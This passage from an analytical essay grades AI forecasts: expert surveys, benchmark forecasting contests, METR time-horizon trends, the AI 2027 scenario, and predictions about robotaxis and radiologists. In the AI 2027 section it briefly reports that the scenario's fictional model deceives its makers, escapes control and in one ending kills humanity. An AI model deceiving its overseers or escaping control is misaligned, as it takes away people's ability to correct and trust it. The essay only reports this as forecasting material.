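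Another objection is that knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone good at predicting it. Grace notes that the group's combined forecast could be good even though individual researchers disagree widely, since errors in opposite directions cancel out. In 2022, however, the combined forecasts were too late for all five of ChatGPT's milestones. Averaging removes only independent errors, and hardly anyone on the panel expected language models to improve so fast. Practice in forecasting doesn't fully solve the problem either, since the superforecasters of 2022 underestimated spending on training runs.

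## Forecasting contests on AI test scores

Forecasting contests avoid two weaknesses of the surveys, hurried answers and dates decades away. Before a contest opens, the organisers write down what will settle each question. They ask for probabilities, choose dates a few months or years ahead, and score the answers when the results come in. Many contests offer prize money or publish a ranking, which gives participants a reason to do some research before answering. Most contests on AI use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring AI systems, because a benchmark produces a number.

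Participants often assign probabilities to the full range of possible scores, so a grader can see how surprising a result was. If the result falls at a forecaster's 60th percentile, the forecaster gave a 60% chance to a lower score. For a well-calibrated forecaster, about half of results fall above the 50th percentile and one in twenty above the 95th.

### Steinhardt's contest on mathematics and exams

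In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, offered professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind $5,000 in prizes for each of four benchmarks. They predicted the best score any AI system would reach by 30 June in each of the next four years. One benchmark, MATH, which Steinhardt's group had created, contains problems from competitions for strong high-school students. Another, MMLU, contains multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level, and guessing gets about 25% of them right. The other two tested whether programs could recognise actions in videos and identify images that someone had altered to fool them.

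The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest opened. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the result was 50.3%, which they had not expected until 2025. On MMLU they expected a rise from 44% to 57%, and the result was about 68%. Both results fell in the far tail of the forecasters' distributions. The journalist Kelsey Piper, who wrote about the contest with Ajeya Cotra in 2023, says the forecasters thought any MATH score above 20% was extremely unlikely. Progress was also somewhat faster than they expected on video, but somewhat slower on the altered images.

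The MATH result was partly due to luck. Google's model Minerva, which scored the 50.3%, came out on the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so if Steinhardt had chosen a date one day earlier, the forecasters would have been slightly too optimistic, though still badly wrong about the following months.

Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution participants could enter. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought that a wider one might have covered the MMLU result, but probably not the MATH result. Steinhardt had paid the Samotsvety group about $2,500 for a separate forecast of MATH scores in 2026, which had no such limit. They gave only about a one-in-four chance to a score above 50.3%, even with four more years for progress.

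AI researchers would probably have done no better than the Hypermind forecasters, though hardly any had recorded a forecast. Steinhardt had thought their forecasts for MATH were too aggressive, and he believed he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what AI could do.

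Some forecasters did much better a year later. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own probability distributions for scores in June 2023. MATH reached 69.6%, at his 41st percentile, and MMLU reached 86.4%, at his 66th. Forecasters on Metaculus did about as well as he did. The Hypermind forecasters also did well on MATH this time, but the MMLU result again fell far outside their distribution. The paper that reported the 69.6% MATH score also included one about ten points higher, which didn't count because the system had trained on data that the contest's rules excluded.

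### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The 2022 tournament that supplied the forecasts of computing costs discussed earlier also had questions on AI test scores. The organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, who argued with one another and could revise their answers. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had been settled by events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened on four AI questions:

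| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off than the experts on every question. On the Olympiad, an annual contest for school pupils, both groups did worse than if they had always said 50%, which earns a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). The superforecasters scored 0.95 and the experts 0.84.

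One cause may have been outdated information. In the first round of the tournament, the superforecasters gave a MATH score above 55% in 2024 only a 5% chance, although Minerva had just scored 50.3%. They raised their forecasts later. Discussion didn't always help. Both groups ended up predicting that the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost between $100 million and $180 million, which is less than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5 in 2025. A commenter on Piper's article looked up the details and found that the experts had started with much higher figures and lowered them after talking to the superforecasters.

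Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The experts did better on AI but worse on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. For 2024, the superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram and the experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so their better results on AI may come as much from enthusiasm for their subject as from knowledge of it.

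Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which favoured such rules. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but it didn't beat the rule that extends the trend.

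### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, held a contest between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 on what would happen by the end of 2025. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, report that 421 people took part. OpenAI announced its model o3, which did much better than earlier models on several benchmarks, while the survey was open. Epoch AI later compared the median forecasts with the results:

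| Question | When people made their forecasts | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 matches an expert's solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 55%, or 72% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
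| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Epoch AI judged the benchmark forecasts good, except the one for Cybench. It called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the best known score was 66.3%. It has since raised that score to 72.6%, which makes the forecast nearly 13 points too low.

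The almost perfect forecast for FrontierMath is also less impressive than it looks. People who answered before o3 gave a median so low that o3 exceeded it within weeks, a year before the deadline. People who answered afterwards gave a median somewhat above the final result. The overall median of 40% fell between these two errors. The starting score of 24% may have misled the second group, since it was OpenAI's own measurement of o3, and the highest score Epoch AI later found for the model was about 19%.

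The organisers caused part of the error on Cybench. They told respondents that the best score was 35%, but Binksmith and colleagues later learned that the US government's AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Some respondents also thought companies would hesitate to report high scores, because skill at these tasks suggests that a model could help attackers. Only three or four people answered each of the same questions on Metaculus' *AI Survey* in February 2025, and their forecasts of 62% for Cybench and 52% for OSWorld were also too low.

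The revenue forecasts were the furthest off. The $4.7 billion starting figure was out of date because the amount for OpenAI came from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the three companies' revenue at about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure would have given $19.2 billion, far below the result.

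About a third of the respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. These ranges contained the result 87% of the time for RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 70% for Cybench and 58% for revenue. These respondents judged their uncertainty fairly well on some benchmarks but were much too confident about revenue.

The survey also covered OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models could be. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise to "high". In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave this question unresolved, because OpenAI had replaced its rating system. Epoch AI nevertheless reports the answer as yes, because GPT-5.2 seems to have met the old standard.

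The respondents were not typical of AI researchers or of the public. AI Digest recruited them mainly through X and its newsletter, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Those who expected it by 2030 were no more accurate about benchmarks than those who expected it later. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* suggests that, naively, if a group with a median of 2030 forecasts benchmarks well, the world is roughly on track for that date. The equal accuracy of the two groups is a reason to doubt this, because people can expect the same test scores next year and still disagree by decades about when high-level machine intelligence will arrive.

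### Forecasts overtaken within months

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a continuing panel of AI scientists, economists, people in industry and superforecasters. In November and December 2025 it asked them to predict the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

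The apparent error of five years amounts to a difference of three problems. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, while 14% would be about two. The leading models had previously solved one problem each, and three different ones between them. The superforecasters also disagreed widely around the median, and a quarter of them expected at least 60% by 2030.

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026 the panel predicted the longest time horizon any AI system would reach by the end of the year. A system's time horizon here is the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, at which it succeeds 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public. On 8 May, METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, reported 3 hours 6 minutes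 for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes this result as already within the range of the experts' predictions. The result had passed only the public's median, but more than seven months of the forecast period remained.

Unexpectedly fast progress is less likely to discredit a forecast that gives the probability of an event by a deadline. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. If AI did this years before 2040, 60% still wouldn't be a bad forecast, because the median expert thought the event more likely than not and "by 2040" includes every earlier year.

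In January 2026, Cotra's own median forecast for the longest time horizon at 50% success was 24 hours by December. In February, she called this much too low in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. That measurement was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks of that length.

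She also chose ten tasks. She gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do five of them by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of the other five. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives her verdicts as of 13 August. AI had clearly done two of the likelier tasks: finishing a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old, and solving the hardest problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad, where several AI systems got a perfect score. It had probably also made a simple visual novel. Among the unlikely tasks, only writing a publishable mathematics paper was close to done. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, but she wasn't sure they could explain the work well enough for a journal.

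Cotra concluded that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her tally only modestly supports this. Her probabilities implied five successes by December, and by August AI had two clear successes and two arguable ones. None of the tasks' deadlines had passed yet, and she relied heavily on two AI models in grading the results.

Participants in the 2026 AI Digest survey had to answer by 25 January, and the questions run to the end of the year. One question is about the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single number. Cotra's median forecast in January was 169. By April, traders in *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, a play-money prediction market on Manifold, put the chance of a score of 170 or more at roughly 73%.

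### Do forecasters always underestimate AI?

The best-known errors, on MATH, MMLU and the Olympiad, were all underestimates, but forecasters have also overestimated scores. Cotra came third in the AI Digest contest despite overestimating progress on nearly every benchmark. The main exception, she explains on Planned Obsolescence, was FrontierMath, which she had forecast a week before o3 appeared. She also underestimated revenue, predicting only $17 billion, whereas forecasters usually underestimate test scores and overestimate practical use. Three named members of the AI Futures Project, who expected rapid progress, ranked 10th, 16th and 41st, and their worst forecasts were overestimates of SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench scores.

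Metaculus provides a larger sample. In 2019 Open Philanthropy paid the site to run 111 questions on AI, with prizes, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. Open Philanthropy (2023) found that the pooled results were spread evenly over the percentiles of the forecasts, as they should be for an unbiased forecaster, but this was because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Forecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, though that error could have been due to chance.

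Some of those other measures have little to do with progress in AI. Several questions concerned the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Another measure, the number of new papers over six months, may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field. Most questions also closed before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The study is therefore better evidence that people underestimated benchmark scores than that they overestimated AI's wider effects.

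Forecasters on Metaculus have also been overconfident. When they were too optimistic in the Open Philanthropy tournament, the result was more likely to fall below their 10th percentile than between their 10th and 50th. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, from 2021, also found overconfidence, with surprises in both directions. A critic called the site's yes-or-no forecasts on AI close to chance. Metaculus replied that the forecasts' Brier score of 0.207 was clearly better than a coin flip's 0.25, and that the critic had used only a small subset of its questions. A calibrated forecaster who gave one answer a probability of about 70% on every question would score roughly the same, so these forecasts contained some information, but not much.

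Benchmark scoring also makes underestimates look worse, because a record score can't fall. On MATH, where the record was 6.9% and the forecast 12.7%, the Hypermind forecasters could have been at most 5.8 points too high but up to 87.3 points too low. The largest errors in a contest on benchmarks with low starting scores will therefore be underestimates, even if forecasters guess too high and too low equally often. The MATH forecast was still poor, because it gave almost no probability to a score near the result.

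The questions are also not independent. The same language models raised the scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, and Epoch AI notes that the five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey tend to rise together. The experts in the 2022 tournament gave each of the four AI results between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, we could multiply these ratios, and the evidence would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. If one unexpected advance caused all four results, the ratio is closer to 3 to 1. Forecasters clearly missed the advance in language models of 2022 and 2023. Since then, their benchmark forecasts have been too low more often than too high, but the errors have been smaller and less consistent.

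### From test scores to useful work

A more basic objection is that people who predict a test score correctly may still know little about how useful AI will be. Benchmark tasks have clear goals and answers that a computer can check. Epoch AI points out that the RE-Bench problems give quick feedback and rarely involve several tasks at once, unlike research at an AI company, where people work with millions of lines of code. A system could match experts on RE-Bench without being able to automate their jobs. On OSWorld, the best score in 2025 roughly equalled the 72.4% that computer science students achieved, but a typical task took the students only about two minutes.

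Cotra's milestones for 2026 show the same difference. She notes that she chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which favours AI. AI progress in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, was well ahead of her forecast. But she found no sign of an AI system that could plan a wedding for 100 guests, although it would have plenty of customers, and she thought current systems lacked the reliability and judgment to do it. She was also unsure whether AI could organise a child's birthday party, although every part of the job seemed within its abilities.

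The revenue result is the best evidence against this objection. The AI Digest respondents expected faster progress than almost anyone, and sales still came to nearly twice their forecast. Customers had evidently found uses for the models that justified paying for them. But the $30.4 billion is the revenue of three companies, and it includes trials that customers later abandoned. A firm that buys a coding assistant adds to the total even if it produces no more software than before.

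## The AI 2027 scenario and the length of tasks AI can do

A benchmark score is usually a percentage, and ten points on one test can't be compared with ten points on another. METR instead measures a system by its time horizon, the length of the tasks it can do at a given success rate, usually 50%. The Forecasting Research Institute's question used 80%. Forecasters extend the trend in time horizons much as Moravec and Kurzweil extended the trend in computer hardware. The best-known forecast of this kind is AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025.

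### How METR measures a time horizon

METR uses self-contained tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do them as fast as they can. The length of a task is normally the geometric mean of the successful times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an AI system then attempts each task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results. The curve can be written as:

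chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs to do the task, *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%.

The horizon measures tasks by how long they take a person, and the AI usually finishes them several times faster. The even chance of success is an average over tasks of that length, so the chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes when METR first measured it. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

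The journalist Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives most of these values, some of which METR has revised since first publishing them:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
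| Claude Mythos Preview | measured spring 2026 | at least 16 hours |

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. After enlarging its set of tasks, METR (2026) calculated a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024. Much of the difference between these estimates comes from which years they include. In the table, the horizon doubles about every six months between GPT-4 and o1, and about every three and a half months between o1 and Opus 4.6.

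The recent values are very uncertain, because to measure a model's horizon METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the set. If Opus 4.6's horizon was about 5 hours, the bottom of METR's confidence interval, the doubling time since o1 would be nearly five months. METR now warns on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

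The improvement needed to double the horizon also varies. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as those taking 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. But this can't explain why the trend got faster, because models covered most of the easier range before 2025 and the horizon grew faster afterwards.

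### Extending the trend to a month of work

A working month is about 167 hours. Getting there from 16 hours takes log₂(167 ÷ 16), or about 3.4 doublings. At four months per doubling, that is a little over 13 months, or mid-2027 if the count starts in May 2026. At seven months per doubling, it is about 24 months, or spring 2028. The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The starting value is right. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, estimates that a systematic error in the human times could change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That would move the date by about five months at the faster rate and eight at the slower.
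- The doubling time stays the same, even if companies run short of chips or AI speeds up AI research.
- Succeeding half the time is good enough. The Mythos preview's horizon at 80% success was only 3 hours 6 minutes. Starting there, the wait is 23 months at the faster rate and 40 at the slower.
- A month of work is like a short task, only longer. Many month-long projects depend on other people, and their goals change along the way.

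METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and published the results in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models do worse on tasks that require judgment.

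### What AI 2027 predicted

AI 2027 follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. In 2025 AI agents are impressive in demonstrations but unreliable at work. OpenBrain focuses on building AI that speeds up AI research. Early in 2027 China steals one of OpenBrain's models, and soon afterwards the company has an AI that programs better than its best engineers. Each model helps build the next, so progress accelerates until OpenBrain has superintelligence at the end of the year.

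The story splits into two endings when OpenBrain's staff find evidence that their newest model is deceiving them. In one, the company keeps racing against China and AI eventually kills humanity. In the other, the company slows down and builds models that people can control.

AI 2027 based its dates partly on METR's trend. It estimated how long a time horizon an AI would need to replace programmers, and gave considerable weight to the possibility that each doubling would take less time than the last. The effect is small over the first few doublings but grows with each one. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, twenty doublings take 35 months, instead of 80 at a constant pace. Infinitely many would take only 40 months, at which point the time horizon would be infinite.

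Readers soon noticed that the curve was too steep. In *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a LessWrong discussion, one commenter read the accelerating line as predicting an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5 had recently reached 25 minutes. The Mythos preview, measured in May 2026, was still below four hours.

The authors didn't all expect these events in 2027. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland explains that the dates roughly matched lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and his colleagues' were later, though they still considered 2027 the most likely single year. A forecast with a long tail of later dates has a median later than its most likely year. A detailed story also has to give one date for each event, even if that exact sequence is unlikely.

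### Kokotajlo's earlier forecast

AI 2027 got attention partly because of Kokotajlo's 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like", which predicted the next five years of AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander writes that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then lists exceptions. Kokotajlo predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in 2024 and that AI would beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI propaganda that didn't happen.

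In two of these three errors, Kokotajlo predicted a date that was too late, so the essay doesn't suggest that he habitually expects AI too soon. But Alexander, who judged the essay, was a co-author of AI 2027. The essay is a narrative without stated probabilities, so nobody can give it a Brier score, and it is hard to know how many well-informed people would have predicted much the same in 2021.

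### How the authors graded AI 2027

In February 2026 the scenario's authors compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened. They gave each measurable prediction a "pace", where 100% means that a quantity changed as fast as in the scenario and 50% means that it changed half as fast. They put the overall pace at about 65%, as Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports.

That figure depends on how they averaged. They grouped the predictions by subject first, because seven of the 15 were about computing power. Without the grouping, the mean was 75% and the median 84%.

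One low score also came from overestimating the starting point. Before METR published a study that found AI was slowing experienced programmers down, the AI Futures Project had overestimated how much AI was speeding up programmers in early 2025. In a comment on its blog, the project explains that its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the beginning of the year. The measured pace was therefore only 17%, although the project thought AI's contribution had grown. Revenue, by contrast, grew faster than in the scenario.

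They raised the overall figure to about 75% in July 2026. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70% to 90%.

The authors judged most of AI 2027's qualitative predictions to be on schedule. As AI 2027 predicted, companies advertised agents as personal assistants and few people used them. Coding agents sold much better, with Claude Code bringing in over $500 million a year by September 2025. But the leading American companies were within about two months of one another, while AI 2027 gave OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months. AI also helped less with the parts of research other than coding. The authors admit that some correct statements were easy, such as that companies write rules for their models' behavior, which was already true at publication.

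All these grades come from people with a reputation at stake, but they published a spreadsheet of the measurable predictions and first concluded that progress had been slower than they predicted. Outsiders can check a revenue figure more easily than the judgment that a paragraph of the story "seems correct". The scenario's most alarming claims, about AI deceiving its makers and escaping control, mostly concern 2027 and later.

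### Medians that moved later and then earlier

During 2025 the authors' forecasts moved later. In December they revised their model and forecast an "automated coder" in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034, about four years later than before, according to 一色 in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*. An automated coder is an AI so good that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The article attributes the delay to limits on electricity, data centres and chips.

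By August 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland and colleagues conceded that their use of time horizons had "huge weaknesses". They didn't know what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and they disagreed about how much the trend would accelerate.

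They now preferred to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. A simple version assumes that the excess of uplift over one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would mean an uplift of 20. The excess would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028.

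The weak point is the starting uplift of 2. A METR study had measured 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees had reported an average of 4. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to about May 2029, and starting from 4 moves it to about September 2027. Uplift, time horizons and revenue all gave similar dates in the authors' full model, which they found somewhat reassuring, although the same people chose the inputs for all three.

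Their forecasts changed sharply in November 2026, after METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

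In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, a speedup five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher", able to replace a company's entire research staff, in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also put the chance of AI able to automate all white-collar work arriving before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

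Less than three months earlier, a speed-up this large by November had less than a 4% chance even in Kokotajlo's version of their model. Either the model was badly wrong or METR's estimate is too high, and outsiders can't easily tell which. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

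In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi agrees that forecasts should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks some people are overreacting after ignoring months of similar evidence. The AI 2027 authors were right to revise their forecasts when they got new data, but their medians moved by several years in each direction within 20 months, so the forecasts should have wide margins of error.

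### Are longer tasks more useful work?

Many readers took METR's first results to mean that AGI would arrive within five years. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argues that the study provides little evidence about AGI, except against the most aggressive forecasts. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which announced the results, also cautioned that models still couldn't reliably do the job of a remote executive assistant.

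In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis object to measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus adds that a 50% success rate is no evidence of reliability, and that a 16-hour horizon on software tasks doesn't mean AI can discuss the plot of a new two-hour film. METR replies that the horizon at 80% success, though much shorter, has grown at a similar rate. It doesn't report a 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

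In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. The sampling problem affects the horizons more than the trend. ErnestScribbler found that handling the human times differently changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But the published data can't rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which could make the doubling time wrong too.

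METR accepts much of the first objection. Its tasks, like those in other benchmarks, are tidier than real work, and mistakes in them rarely carry a penalty. The people it times are also new to each task, so an eight-hour horizon is closer to what a new employee can do in a day than to what an experienced one can. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends in other kinds of work, including self-driving and computer use, but the time horizons themselves differed widely.

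Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* tests the forecasts more directly, by comparing them with data from inside OpenAI and Google. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that AI could do at OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly than either AI 2027 or an extension of METR's trend implied. Naam has little data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration, so progress there may be different.

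Other tests agree with Naam's data. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its index of AI capabilities.

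## Predictions about drivers, radiologists and office jobs

A forecast of AI's effect on society must predict both when a system will be able to do the work and how long it will then take to spread. Predictions about spread have a separate track record, and a forecaster who is right about when a system will be able to do the work can still be wrong by decades about when it will affect society.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide the process into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require new laws and new ways of running a company. Narayanan and Kapoor expect delays at every stage.

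### Driverless cars by 2020

In a 2015 TED talk Chris Urmson, who then led Google's self-driving car project, said that his eldest son was 11 and could get a driving licence in four and a half years, and that his team was committed to making sure that didn't happen. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis (driverless taxis) on the road the following year.

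Tesla had none by the end of 2020. Urmson's old project, by then called Waymo, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in October 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area. The prediction came true if it meant that some members of the public could ride in a driverless car by 2020, but not if it meant that teenagers would no longer need to learn to drive, which they still do in 2026.

*Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that Waymo's service had expanded to 14 US cities by September 2026. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1.53 million rides in California that month, 50% more than a year before. That is about 51,000 rides a day in a state of about 39 million people.

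Waymo's cars still need a lot of support. The company stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026. Between July and September, its cars in California drove 48% of their miles without a passenger, and its remote staff helped a car about once every 200 miles. Waymo claims its cars have 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas. That figure comes from the company's own analysis of more than 220 million miles, according to Asianet Newsable's *Waymo Opens Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas*.

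The optimists were therefore roughly right about when cars would be able to drive themselves in some places, but their dates for cars doing so nearly everywhere were far too early.

### Hinton's advice on radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later won a Nobel Prize, told an audience, "People should stop training radiologists now." The New Republic quotes his reason, which was that deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) would obviously do better than radiologists within five years. He added, "It might be 10 years." The first deadline passed in 2021. The second passed in November 2026, by the reckoning of a commenter in *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*

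In *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016*, the economist Joshua Gans separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over image diagnosis from his advice to stop training radiologists. The advice looks very poor. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology, and vacancy rates were at an all-time high. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, over 48% more than in 2015. The Mayo Clinic had 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

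The prediction is harder to grade, because a hospital can employ more radiologists even while AI reads more of its scans. Gans cites the writer Deena Mousa, who found that most radiology models detect a single condition in one type of image. A radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover even a modest share of a day's cases. The models work well where developers have plenty of clearly labelled images, which they lack for many conditions.

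Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and was thinking only of image analysis. In AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he says he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expects AI and radiologists to interpret most images together, a much weaker claim than the one he made in 2016. A doctor in training, writing in The New Republic, knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

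Gans thinks we should be more confident about other jobs because radiology is doing well despite having seemed so clearly at risk. But regulators and insurers protect radiologists in ways they don't protect copywriters or translators, and Narayanan and Kapoor report substantial job losses in both those occupations.

### The estimate that 47% of jobs were at risk

Frey and Osborne (2013) estimated in *The Future of Employment* that 47% of US employment was in occupations at high risk of computerisation. They described these occupations as "potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two".

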